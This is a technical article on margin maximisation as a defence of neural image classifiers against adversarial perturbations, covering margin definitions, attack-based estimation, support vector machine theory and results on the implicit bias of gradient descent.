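# Margin maximisation as a defence of neural classifiers against adversarial perturbations

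## What is a classifier's margin, and why does it measure robustness?

Margin maximisation is a way to train neural networks so that small, deliberate changes to an input do not change the network's answer. It addresses adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier go wrong. In the research literature these are mostly images, and the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. Szegedy et al. and Biggio et al. described such inputs in 2013.

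A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each class, and a small change can move an input near the edge of its region into another. Defences that maximise the margin try to move the edge away from the training inputs. Support vector machines, a family of classifiers older than today's deep networks, use the same idea.

### Distance to the boundary

A network with K classes turns an input x into K numbers, the class scores or logits, and predicts the class with the highest score. The decision boundary consists of the inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. An adversarial perturbation is a vector δ, with one entry per input value, that an attacker adds to x to move it across the boundary into a wrong class.

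A norm measures the size of δ. The l2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The l∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. An l∞ limit lets an attacker change every pixel value by a small amount, whereas an l2 limit restricts the total change, which the attacker can spread over the image or concentrate in a few pixels.

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, define the margin of an input x with correct label y as the length of the shortest perturbation that makes the classifier wrong:

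margin(x, y) = min ‖δ‖, over all δ for which the classifier gets x + δ wrong.

They call the δ that attains this minimum the shortest successful perturbation. An input that the network misclassifies has a margin of zero, because no perturbation is needed. For an input that the network classifies correctly, the margin is the distance to the nearest decision boundary.

The similarly named logit margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Its sign shows which side of the decision boundary an input is on, but its size does not measure the input's distance from that boundary. Multiplying every logit by ten makes every logit margin ten times larger, but the boundary does not move because each input keeps the same top-scoring class.

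If the two scores of a two-class linear classifier differ by w·x, the l2 distance from x to the boundary is |w·x| / ‖w‖, as Wu and Yu (2019) note in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*. For w = (3, 4) and x = (1, 0.5), the gap between the scores and the length of w are both 5, so the margin is 1. Replacing w with 10w raises both to 50 and leaves the margin at 1. Changing the norm, however, does alter the margin. An attacker under an l∞ limit can reach the boundary by subtracting 5/7 from both entries of x, so the l∞ margin of the same input is about 0.71.

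Deep networks have no such formula. Wu and Yu point out that computing the margin of a single input exactly is NP-hard for these networks, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Almost every margin reported in this field is therefore an estimate, and it matters a good deal whether the estimate is too high or too low.

### From single margins to robust accuracy

The usual measure of a defence is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly when an attacker may add any perturbation of length up to ε, the perturbation budget. Some perturbation within the budget will succeed exactly when the input's margin is ε or less, because the margin is the length of the shortest successful perturbation. Robust accuracy at ε is therefore the share of inputs whose margin exceeds ε, which is how Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) express it in *Adversarial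 Frontiers*. At ε = 0 it equals ordinary accuracy, and as ε grows it can only fall, dropping each time ε reaches some input's margin. A plot of robust accuracy against ε therefore contains the same information as the distribution of margins.

The literature often summarises that distribution by the minimum margin, which is the smallest margin over the training set, or by the average margin, which is the mean. The two can give sharply different results, as in this invented case with two networks and four inputs.

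| | Margins of the four inputs | Minimum margin | Average margin | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 75% | 75% |
| Network B | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 100% | 0% |

Network B, which has the larger minimum margin, is more robust at the smaller budget, while network A, which has the larger average margin, is more robust at the larger one. Both the minimum and the average margin can be read from the curve if it is drawn for the same inputs. For a network that makes no errors on clean inputs, the minimum margin is the budget at which the curve first drops below 100%. The average margin is the area under the curve, since each of n inputs contributes a strip of height 1/n whose width is its margin.

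Papers define the margin differently for inputs that the network misclassifies. Ding and colleagues set the margin of these inputs to zero, so a single training error makes the minimum margin zero. Wu and Yu set it to the negative of the distance to the boundary, but average the absolute values. A misclassified input far from the boundary therefore raises their average margin, although it does not improve robust accuracy. The discrepancy is small for a network with few errors.

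Real networks show the same kind of reversal as the invented pair. Scionis and colleagues measured 20 defended networks on 1,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. One network, trained against l1, l2 and l∞ perturbations together (the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries), reached a robust accuracy of 58.9% at an l2 budget of 0.5. Another, trained only against l∞ perturbations, reached 71.1%. The curves cross at larger budgets, and the first network has a marginally larger area under the whole curve. Its average margin is therefore slightly larger, even though far fewer of its inputs have a margin above 0.5. As Scionis and colleagues varied the l2 budget, 17 of the 20 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking.

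A defence can therefore raise the average margin without improving robust accuracy at the budget of interest, by pushing the boundary further from inputs that were already safe. For small perturbations, robust accuracy depends on the lower end of the margin distribution, but not necessarily on the minimum. In a test set of 10,000 images, a single image with a tiny margin sets the minimum but lowers robust accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

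### Estimating margins by attack

Since exact margins are out of reach, researchers attack the network and count what survives. One kind of attack fixes the budget and looks for the perturbation within it that gives the highest loss, the loss being a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at the input or at a random point near it, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, takes a step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and, if the step has left the ball of radius ε, projects the result back into it. In symbols, each round computes

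x_new = P(x_old + η ∇L(x_old)),

where L is the loss, η the step size and P the projection, which also keeps pixel values in their legal range. For an l∞ budget the attack uses only the signs of the gradient's entries. After some tens or hundreds of rounds the attacker checks whether the network now gives a wrong answer. The outcome is a yes or no for one value of ε.

A minimum-norm attack instead searches for the shortest perturbation that succeeds, using methods that some defences also use. It returns the length of that perturbation for each input, so a single run gives an estimate of the whole curve.

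Both kinds of attack can overestimate margins and robust accuracy, but never underestimate them. A successful perturbation proves that the margin is no larger than the perturbation's length, while a failed search does not prove that no adversarial perturbation exists. A weak attack therefore makes a network look more robust than it is.

The scale of the logits can cause this. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) explain that when logits are large, the network assigns its preferred class a probability so close to 1 that the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic. PGD then has no direction to follow. They ran PGD on a published CIFAR-10 defence at an l∞ budget of 0.031 and found that the gradient vanished in almost every coordinate. Dividing all the logits by a constant,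 which moves no boundary, made the attack work much better. On the full test set, a refined PGD attack with the cross-entropy loss left 79.67% of the images correctly classified, and a broader set of attacks left 40.22%. Researchers call it gradient masking when a classifier resists gradient-based attacks because its gradients are uninformative and not because its margins are large. A defence that inflates logit margins can cause it by accident.

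The broader set was AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's ensemble of four attacks (two variants of PGD, one minimum-norm attack and one random search that uses no gradients), which counts an input as robust only if all four fail. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack to rank defences by their robust accuracy at fixed budgets. AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. At its standard l2 budgets, Scionis and colleagues' larger ensemble of minimum-norm attacks found robust accuracies 1.5 percentage points lower on average, across 13 networks that were not used to design the ensemble.

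The attack that fixes a budget also supplies the most common defence. In adversarial training, the trainer attacks the current network with PGD at every step, and then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs in place of the originals. Formally, the training seeks the weights θ that minimise

the average over the training set of max L(θ; x + δ, y), where the maximum runs over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

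The budget ε is the same for every input and stays fixed throughout training. Ding and colleagues regard this as the method's basic weakness, because too small an ε leaves the network fragile, too large an ε reduces its accuracy, and a single value is unlikely to suit both an ambiguous image and a clear one. They therefore replace the fixed ε with each input's own margin. Their objection does not show that adversarial training leaves margins small, and Croce and Hein found in 2020 that the most robust networks in their tests were trained with variants of it.

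### How small is a small perturbation?

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all, which researchers scale to lie between 0 and 1. They usually limit the l2 norm of a perturbation to 0.5. A perturbation of that size spread evenly over the image changes each value by 0.5/√3072, or about 0.009, which is 2.3 steps on the 0 to 255 scale that image files use for colours. An attacker could instead change 100 values by 0.05 each, or a single value by 0.5.

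The usual l∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, about 0.031. A perturbation that changes every value by this much has an l2 length of 1.74, three and a half times the l2 budget. Still, neither budget contains the other, because the l2 budget allows large changes to a few values that the l∞ budget excludes. Robustness in one norm also may not carry over to another. In Scionis and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, the network with the best l∞ curve came sixteenth of 20 under l2.

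For MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein used an l∞ budget of 0.3, nearly a third of the range from black to white. They tested no MNIST network trained for l2 robustness, and RobustBench has no MNIST leaderboard, so l2 results on MNIST, unlike those on CIFAR-10, lack a reference budget. An l2 budget is meaningful only relative to the number of input values. On ImageNet, which contains much larger photographs, the usual l2 budget is 3, six times the CIFAR-10 figure. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, this is about 2 steps in 255 per value, slightly less than on CIFAR-10.

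Perturbations of these sizes are enough to defeat an undefended network. The model tables that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues distribute with the *RobustBench* software include a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training that classifies 94.78% of clean test images correctly, but 0.00% at an l2 budget of 0.5. Virtually every image it gets right therefore has a margin of at most 0.5. The best defended network in the same table classifies 84.97% correctly at that budget, so at most about 85% of its margins exceed 0.5.

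Researchers disagree somewhat about whether the budgets are small. Croce and colleagues take them from earlier work, which chose them so that an image's true label should stay the same. That is a weaker requirement than invisibility, and Ding and colleagues cite evidence that perturbations within commonly used budgets are not always imperceptible. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) adds that AutoAttack at the l∞ budget of 8/255 alters images so much that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them. This finding concerns l∞ attacks and a system with a detector in front of the classifier. It is relevant to how realistic the test is, but much less to whether a network that fails it has small margins.

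Robustness to small perturbations is also only part of what one might want from a classifier. Croce and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient. In an example from their software package, the ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, while three networks adversarially trained for l∞ robustness classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog that dense changes an image by far more than 8/255 per value, and a margin guarantees nothing about perturbations larger than the margin. Croce and colleagues report that adversarial training does help when results are averaged over many kinds of corruption.

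## How far does the analogy with support vector machines reach?

A support vector machine (SVM) is the linear classifier with the largest possible minimum margin on its training set. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) traces the method to Boser and colleagues in 1992, and its roots to Vapnik and Lerner in 1963. The usual argument for SVMs concerns accuracy on new data, not robustness. Much of what makes the method work for linear classifiers does not carry over to neural networks.

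### The hard margin

Take two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and a classifier that predicts the sign of w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights and b is a number called the bias. The decision boundary is the flat surface on which w·x + b = 0, and w is perpendicular to it. The shortest path from x to the boundary therefore runs along w. Moving from x to x − tw lowers w·x + b by t‖w‖², so the value reaches zero at t = (w·x + b)/‖w‖². The length of that path is the earlier distance formula with a bias added:

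|w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

If the classifier gets x right, then y(w·x + b) is positive and the margin of x is y(w·x + b)/‖w‖. The SVM is the choice of w and b that makes the smallest of these margins as large as possible:

maximise, over w and b, the minimum over i of y_i(w·x_i + b) / ‖w‖.

Since rescaling w and b together changes no margin, this problem has infinitely many equivalent solutions. The convention is to fix the scale so that y(w·x + b) = 1 for the training point nearest the boundary. The margin of that point is then 1/‖w‖, and the largest margin belongs to the smallest ‖w‖:

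minimise ½‖w‖² subject to y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 for every training point i.

This is the hard-margin SVM. It has a solution only if the data are linearly separable, meaning that some flat boundary puts every training point on the correct side. The objective is bowl-shaped and the constraints are linear, so only one w is best and standard solvers find it.

The solution satisfies a set of equations known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which recur in every theorem below. Here they require that

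w = Σ α_i y_i x_i, with every α_i ≥ 0, and α_i > 0 only if y_i(w·x_i + b) = 1.

The weight vector is a combination of the training points closest to the boundary, called the support vectors. Any other point could move or disappear without changing the classifier, as long as it came no closer to the boundary than the support vectors.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example. The points (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) have label +1, their negatives (−0.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, −0.5) have label −1, and twelve more points lie farther from the boundary. The maximum-margin solution is w = (0.5, 0.5) with b = 0. The four listed points satisfy their constraints with equality, and the other twelve do not affect the solution. The minimum margin is 1/‖w‖ = √2, or about 1.41.

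### The soft margin

Real data are often not separable. The soft-margin SVM lets each training point fall short of its constraint by an amount ξ_i and charges for the shortfall:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξ_i subject to y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0.

For given w and b, the smallest permitted value of ξ_i is max(0, 1 − y_i(w·x_i + b)), which is the hinge loss. It is zero for points that satisfy the original constraint and increases linearly with the shortfall for the rest. The constant C sets the weight of these shortfalls relative to the size of w. A soft-margin SVM no longer maximises the minimum margin, since it may misclassify a few points if this puts the boundary farther from most of the others.

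### What an SVM guarantees against an attacker

Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation δ of l2 length at most ε to a training point x with label y. This changes y(w·x + b) by y w·δ, which is at least −ε‖w‖ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with equality when δ has length ε and points straight at the boundary. The point therefore stays correctly classified under every such perturbation exactly when y(w·x + b) > ε‖w‖, that is, when its margin exceeds ε. This holds for all training points when ε is smaller than the minimum margin. The hard-margin SVM has the largest minimum margin of any linear classifier, so it keeps every training point correctly classified up to the largest possible ε.

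The guarantee is exact, but it covers only training points and only budgets up to the minimum margin. Above that margin, another linear classifier may well keep more points safe, just as network A overtook network B in the earlier invented example.

The argument extends to other norms. If the attacker is limited to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε in some norm, the greatest possible drop in y(w·x + b) is ε times the dual norm of w, defined as the largest value of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ = 1. The l2 norm is its own dual. The dual of the l∞ norm is the l1 norm, so the l∞ distance to the boundary is |w·x + b| divided by the sum of the absolute weights, which gives the earlier figure of 5/7 for w = (3, 4). Maximising the minimum l∞ margin therefore means minimising the l1 norm of w under the same constraints as before.

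Maximising the l∞ margin instead of the l2 margin can produce a different classifier. For the point (3, 1) with label +1 and the point (−3, −1) with label −1, the ordinary SVM has w = (0.3, 0.1), an l2 margin of 3.16 and an l∞ margin of 2.5. The l∞ version has w = (1/3, 0), which does not use the second coordinate, and both of its margins are 3. Which classifier is more robust therefore depends on whether the attacker's perturbations are bounded in the l2 or the l∞ norm.

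### Robustness as regularisation

For the soft margin, Xu and colleagues proved a connection of another kind. Penalising the size of the weights is a standard way to stop a classifier from fitting its training data too closely, and statisticians call this regularisation. Xu and colleagues showed that the penalty in an SVM is the same thing as protection against a certain attacker. In the l2 case, the two problems

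- minimise the worst total hinge loss that disturbances δ_1, …, δ_m with Σ‖δ_i‖ ≤ c can cause, and
- minimise c‖w‖ + the total hinge loss on the undisturbed points

have the same solutions, provided that the training data are not separable. (The usual SVM penalises ‖w‖² instead of ‖w‖, which amounts to a different choice of c.) If the limit on the disturbances is in the l∞ norm, the penalty becomes c times the l1 norm of w.

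If the data are not separable, the worst-case hinge loss of a linear classifier is exactly the undisturbed loss plus c‖w‖, where c is the attacker's total budget. Every linear classifier then gets some training point wrong, and the hinge loss of that point is already positive, so an attacker who uses the whole budget on it raises its loss by c‖w‖. Splitting the budget among several points cannot do better, because a disturbance of length r raises any single hinge loss by at most r‖w‖. On separable data the attacker may have to use part of the budget before any loss appears, so c‖w‖ is only an upper bound on the increase.

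It is tempting to read this as a proof that SVMs already perform adversarial training. They do not quite, because the budgets differ. The attacker in the theorem has a single budget c for the whole training set, whereas in adversarial training each input has a budget ε of its own. For a linear classifier, the worst hinge loss at one point under a budget of its own is

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖).

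The norm of w is now inside the hinge loss for every training point, and a point far enough from the boundary contributes nothing to the loss. With 1,000 training points, giving each the full budget c allows a total disturbance of 1,000c. Xu and colleagues consider this formulation overly conservative and cite evidence that an ordinary regularised classifier often does better when the disturbance is noise. But the individual budget is appropriate when an attacker can alter every test image separately.

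Xu and colleagues also used the equivalence to explain why SVMs do well on new data. They treated the test set as a disturbed copy of the training set and showed that, as both sets grow, almost every test point lies close to some training point with the same label. Robustness to small disturbances then limits the loss on the test set. The argument applies to inputs drawn from a fixed distribution over a bounded region, and it needs enough data to fill that region. Image data sets with thousands of dimensions are far too small to do so.

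### Where networks differ

A linear classifier's margin has a formula that can be differentiated with respect to w, but finding a network's margin requires a search for the shortest successful perturbation. Ding and colleagues point out that this search is a non-convex problem, so there is no guarantee of finding the shortest one. Another difficulty they identify is that the search runs over the set of successful perturbations, which changes whenever the weights change. Adversarial training avoids this by searching a fixed ball of radius ε.

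Margin maximisation also stops being a convex problem when the SVM is replaced by a network. For an SVM, any w and b that satisfy the KKT conditions are globally optimal. For a network, many different settings of the weights can satisfy the corresponding conditions, some with much smaller margins than others. The initial weights and the training algorithm affect which one training reaches.

The support vectors also play a different role. A few points determine a flat boundary because it is rigid. A network's boundary can bend, so pushing it away from one training image may leave it unchanged near a second and bring it closer to a third. The images with the smallest margins may therefore change during training, and so may the nearest boundary point to each image. A defence has to keep searching for both as the weights change, which accounts for a large part of its computation.

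The margin is more complicated with more than two classes, even for linear classifiers. If class k has score w_k·x, the distance from x to the boundary between its correct class y and a rival class k is (w_y − w_k)·x / ‖w_y − w_k‖, and the margin is the smallest of these distances over all rivals. Suppose one rival scores 2 less than the correct class, with ‖w_y − w_k‖ = 1, and another scores 3 less, with ‖w_y − w_k‖ = 3. The boundaries are then at distances 2 and 1, so the rival with the lower score has the nearer boundary. The common multiclass SVM minimises Σ‖w_k‖² while requiring the correct class to score at least 1 more than every rival. This controls the total size of the weight vectors but not each difference w_y − w_k, so it does not in general maximise the smallest distance.

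### An SVM on the last layer

The last layer of a network is linear. It computes its scores from a feature vector Φ(x), the output of all the earlier layers, and an SVM can work with Φ(x) as easily as with x. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of CNNs via Maximum Margin* (2022) applies an SVM to such features in a method called AT-SVM, which adds the SVM to a convolutional network as an auxiliary classifier during adversarial training. The method uses the SVM to pick out the examples close to the decision boundary and trains only on those. The paper proves that the auxiliary classifier enlarges the margin in the network's high-layer features, and its experiments show improved robustness.

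A margin in feature space is a distance between feature vectors, though, and an attacker changes pixels. Wu and Yu relate the two distances through the Lipschitz constant of Φ, the largest factor by which Φ can stretch the distance between two inputs:

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ ≤ Lip(Φ) · ‖x − x′‖.

To cross the boundary, an attacker must move the features by at least the feature-space margin, and so must move the input by at least that margin divided by Lip(Φ), the Lipschitz constant of the feature map Φ. A larger feature-space margin guarantees a larger input-space margin only if Lip(Φ) does not grow along with it.

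A network can increase the margin in feature space while reducing it in input space, as an invented example shows. Let x = (1, 0.1) have label +1 and −x have label −1. If the features are the inputs themselves, the SVM has a margin of 1.005 in both spaces. Now let the network multiply the second coordinate by 100, so that Φ(x) = (1, 10). The SVM on these features has a feature-space margin of 10.05, ten times as large. In input space, however, its boundary is the line x₁ + 1000x₂ = 0, which is only 0.101 from x, about a tenth of the original margin. This happens because the network stretched a direction in which the two inputs barely differ.

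SVMs that use kernels face a milder form of this problem. A kernel SVM also applies a map Φ before it separates the classes, which lets it draw curved boundaries in input space. Xu and colleagues proved that if the kernel satisfies a weak continuity condition, a short step in input space produces only a short step in feature space, so robustness to feature disturbances implies robustness to input disturbances. For the widely used Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), a step of length r moves the features by at most r/σ, so a feature-space margin of γ guarantees an input-space margin of at least γσ. This works because the kernel, and therefore the relation between the two distances, is fixed before training. A network learns Φ while it learns to separate the classes, so it can raise the feature-space margin just by changing how far a given input step moves the features.

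AT-SVM keeps adversarial training, which acts in input space and may prevent the network from stretching its inputs in practice. If so, the proof about high-layer features does not by itself explain the gain in robustness. Wu and Yu's own defence enlarges the feature-space margin and explicitly penalises weight matrices that stretch their inputs.

### Does ordinary training already maximise the margin?

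The approaches discussed so far add an SVM to a network, but theoretical work suggests that ordinary training already contains one. The training objective of a typical classifier does not explicitly include margins. However, many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, and the training algorithm reaches only some of them. Researchers call this preference the algorithm's implicit bias.

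Soudry and colleagues worked it out for linear classifiers. They considered gradient descent on the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−y w·x)), without a bias term and without any penalty on the weights, on linearly separable data. The loss can always fall further if w grows, so w never settles. Its direction does. With a sufficiently small step size and any starting point, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder,

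where ŵ is the solution of the hard-margin SVM. The remainder stays bounded for almost every data set, and in the exceptional cases it grows no faster than log log t. The direction of w(t) therefore converges to that of the SVM. The proof covers any smooth, decreasing loss whose slope shrinks exponentially.

The exponential explains the result, because each training point contributes to the gradient with a weight of roughly e^(−y w·x). Suppose two points have margins of 1 and 1.5. When ‖w‖ = 10, the nearer point has e⁵, or about 150, times the weight of the other. When ‖w‖ = 20, the ratio is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. As ‖w‖ grows, the points nearest the boundary come to contribute almost all of the gradient, and w becomes a combination of those points with non-negative coefficients, as the SVM's KKT conditions require. Wu and Yu observed this effect in a logistic regression that distinguished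 handwritten zeros from ones. Its minimum margin rose towards the SVM's.

The minimum margin converges to its maximum extremely slowly. After t steps, the loss is proportional to 1/t, but the gap between the margin and its maximum is proportional to 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss by a factor of about a thousand but only halves the gap.

The norm in which the margin grows depends on the algorithm. Soudry and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, leads to the solution with the largest margin relative to the l1 norm of w. By the duality above, that is the classifier with the largest minimum l∞ margin. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) extends the analysis to steepest descent in arbitrary norms. Adam, which adapts the step size of each weight and is very common in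 deep learning, follows neither pattern. When Soudry and colleagues ran it for two million epochs (passes through the training data) on a small two-dimensional data set, it separated the classes but, unlike plain gradient descent, did not approach the l2 SVM.

Programmers often include the bias b by appending a constant 1 to every input. The theorem then holds for the extended inputs, but the solution minimises ‖w‖² + b², whereas an SVM does not penalise b. So the resulting boundary is not exactly the one with the largest minimum margin.

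For deep networks, Soudry and colleagues could prove only a restricted version. They assumed that gradient descent adjusts a single layer, that the loss goes to zero, and that the network's ReLU units (which output max(0, z) for an input z) eventually stop switching on and off for the training points. Under these assumptions, the layer converges in direction to the weights of smallest norm that give every training point a logit margin of at least 1. This has the form of an SVM, but the other layers compute its inputs, and distances between those inputs are not distances between images.

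### Homogeneous networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, removed the restriction to a single layer. A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its weights θ by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^L. Fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU units have this property if they contain no bias terms, and L is then the number of layers. Let q_min be the smallest logit margin over the training set. Since q_min grows when the weights grow, Lyu and Li divide it by the appropriate power of their size and study the normalised margin

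q_min / ‖θ‖^L.

They proved that once the training loss has fallen below a threshold that guarantees perfect training accuracy, a smoothed version of this quantity never decreases again, and the difference between the smoothed and the exact version tends to zero. Any direction in which the weights settle satisfies the KKT conditions of

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to a logit margin of at least 1 on every training point.

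The proof assumes a loss with an exponential tail, as before. For ReLU networks, it also assumes gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Because the problem is not convex, a solution can satisfy the KKT conditions without being globally or even locally optimal.

The problem has the same form as the hard-margin SVM, but ‖θ‖ has a different meaning. In a linear classifier, ‖w‖ is both the size of the weights and the steepness of the score as a function of the input, so dividing the logit margin by it gives a distance. In a network of several layers, the size of the weights only limits how steep the score can be. The normalised margin is therefore a lower bound on the input-space margin for fully connected ReLU networks, while for other homogeneous networks it must first be divided by a Lipschitz constant. The true distance may be far greater than the bound, and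 increasing one does not necessarily increase the other.

Lyu and Li tested the connection on MNIST. They trained a convolutional network without bias terms for up to 10,000 epochs, raising the learning rate as the loss fell so that training did not stall, and saved it at five stages.

| Epochs | Training loss | Normalised margin (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.57 | 99.3% |
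| 75 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.95 | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 1.30 | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 4.61 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 11.8 | 99.1% |

Lyu and Li then estimated the l2 margins with Carlini and Wagner's minimum-norm attack. On the training set, robust accuracy at budgets below 0.3 increased from each stage to the next. On the test set, the five networks had almost the same robust accuracy at budgets below 0.2, and the later ones did better at larger budgets. Between the last two stages the normalised margin grew by a factor of 2.6, but at some budgets robust accuracy improved little or not at all. Lyu and Li suggest that the network's Lipschitz constant may also have changed during training.

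Longer training raised input-space margins in this experiment, but less reliably than it raised the normalised margin, and with little benefit on test images at the smallest perturbation budgets. The attack gives only upper bounds on the input-space margins, and a training loss of 10⁻⁸⁸² implies logit margins of about 2,000, large enough to raise the suspicion of gradient masking. Lyu and Li varied the attack's settings and found the shapes and relative positions of the curves stable, which is somewhat reassuring. The training was also far from ordinary, since losses this small are beyond the range of normal computer arithmetic and Lyu and Li had to rewrite the calculation to handle them. With a constant learning rate, the normalised margin after 10,000 epochs was only about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴.

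### When the bias makes a network fragile

Maximising the normalised margin can even produce a network with a small margin in input space. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) describes a setting in which every network that satisfies Lyu and Li's KKT conditions is easy to attack, although a robust network exists for the same data.

The theorem applies to a two-class ReLU network with one hidden layer of any width. The m training inputs have d entries each and lie on a sphere of radius √d, so a typical entry has a size of about 1. Each class makes up at least a fixed share c of the data. The inputs must also be few enough, and close enough to perpendicular to one another, that m ≤ (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest absolute value of x_i·x_j for two different inputs.

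Under these assumptions, a single vector z, proportional to Σ y_i x_i, changes the network's prediction on every training example when subtracted from the positive examples or added to the negative ones. Its length is at most a constant times √(d/(c²m)). By contrast, a network with at least m hidden units can classify the same data so that every successful perturbation is longer than a constant times √d. No classifier can do better than that order of magnitude, because the inputs are at most 2√d apart.

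The size of the difference depends on the number of training points, m. Within the range the theorem permits, a larger m means a shorter successful perturbation z. If the inputs are almost exactly perpendicular and m is proportional to d, the length of z stays bounded as d grows, while the robust network's margins grow like √d. For inputs drawn at random from the sphere, the theorem allows m to be of order √d/log d, and z then has a length of about d^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors.

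Vardi and colleagues illustrate the cause with two networks. Each of the d training points has the value √d in a different coordinate and zero elsewhere, and half the points are positive and half negative. Both networks have one hidden unit per training point, which adds to the output if the point is positive and subtracts from it if the point is negative. The unit for point x_j computes max(0, 2x_j·x/d − 1) in the robust network and max(0, x_j·x/d) in the fragile one. Both networks output exactly +1 on every positive training point and −1 on every negative one.

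In the robust network, a bias of −1 keeps each unit well below its threshold at every training point except its own. An attacker has to move a training point by at least √d/2 to switch on a second unit or switch off the first. The fragile network has no biases, which makes its weights smaller and its normalised margin larger, but at each training point all the other units are exactly at their thresholds. Starting from a positive example, a perturbation that points a little towards every negative example switches on d/2 units at once. Each subtracts 4/d from the output, so together they lower it by 2, from +1 to −1. This perturbation has length 2√2 whatever d is, and one half as long in the same direction reaches the decision boundary.

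For a CIFAR-10 image, d = 3,072. The normalised margin is then 1/(2d + 4), or 0.00016, for the robust network and 1/(d + 1), or 0.00033, for the fragile one. The input-space margin is at least 27.7 for the robust network and at most 1.41 for the fragile one. Both normalised margins are valid lower bounds on the input-space margin, but they are too loose to show which network is harder to attack.

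The theorem holds for any network width and any initial weights. Since z depends only on the training data, it also works against every network of this type that gradient flow could produce from those data. This matches the familiar observations that one perturbation can work on many inputs and that a perturbation made for one network often works on another.

The result by Vardi and colleagues covers only networks with one hidden layer. For inputs with 3,072 entries, it allows at most 1,024 training points, even if they are all perpendicular, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of that size. Those images are also far from perpendicular, since their pixel values are never negative. Vardi and colleagues relax the restriction on the size of the data set by applying the conditions only to the training points that attain the smallest logit margin. They also tested larger synthetic data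 sets, with up to d^1.5 randomly labelled points drawn at random from the sphere, for d between 100 and 1,000. A single perturbation much shorter than √d still changed the class of all the points whose logit margin was within 10% of the smallest, and these made up at least 92% of the data. Changing the width of the network from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

Vardi and colleagues' main theorem also excludes data that form clusters, as images of the same kind of object might. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) also uses the KKT conditions to study ReLU networks trained on clustered data, and contrasts the implicit bias's benefit to generalisation with its harm to robustness. One step of its proof bounds the total influence of any single cluster on the hidden units.

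These theorems describe training that enlarges logit margins relative to the size of the weights. They do not show that a defence must fail if it trains the network to increase the measured distance to the boundary in input space. In the example with two networks, such training would favour the robust one.

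## How does a defence find the nearest boundary and choose a target class?

To increase the distance to the boundary, a defence must measure that distance for every training image, and again each time the weights change. No efficient method measures it exactly, so most defences treat the network as a linear classifier near the image and then correct the result. With more than two classes, they must also choose which wrong class's boundary to measure the distance to. This class is called the target class.

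### The linearised distance

Let f_k(x) be the score of class k and let y be the correct class. The boundary with class k lies where the two scores are equal. For a small perturbation δ, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

f_y(x + δ) − f_k(x + δ) ≈ f_y(x) − f_k(x) + (∇f_y(x) − ∇f_k(x))·δ,

where the gradients are with respect to the input. The right-hand side is the score gap of a linear classifier with weight vector ∇f_y − ∇f_k. As for an SVM, the distance to its boundary is the gap at x divided by the dual norm of that vector (q = 2 for an l2 attacker and q = 1 for l∞):

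d_k(x) = (f_y(x) − f_k(x)) / ‖∇f_y(x) − ∇f_k(x)‖_q.

The quantity d_k is the linearised distance to class k. The smallest d_k over all wrong classes is an estimate of the margin, and the class that attains it is the natural target. Like the true margin, d_k does not depend on the scale of the logits.

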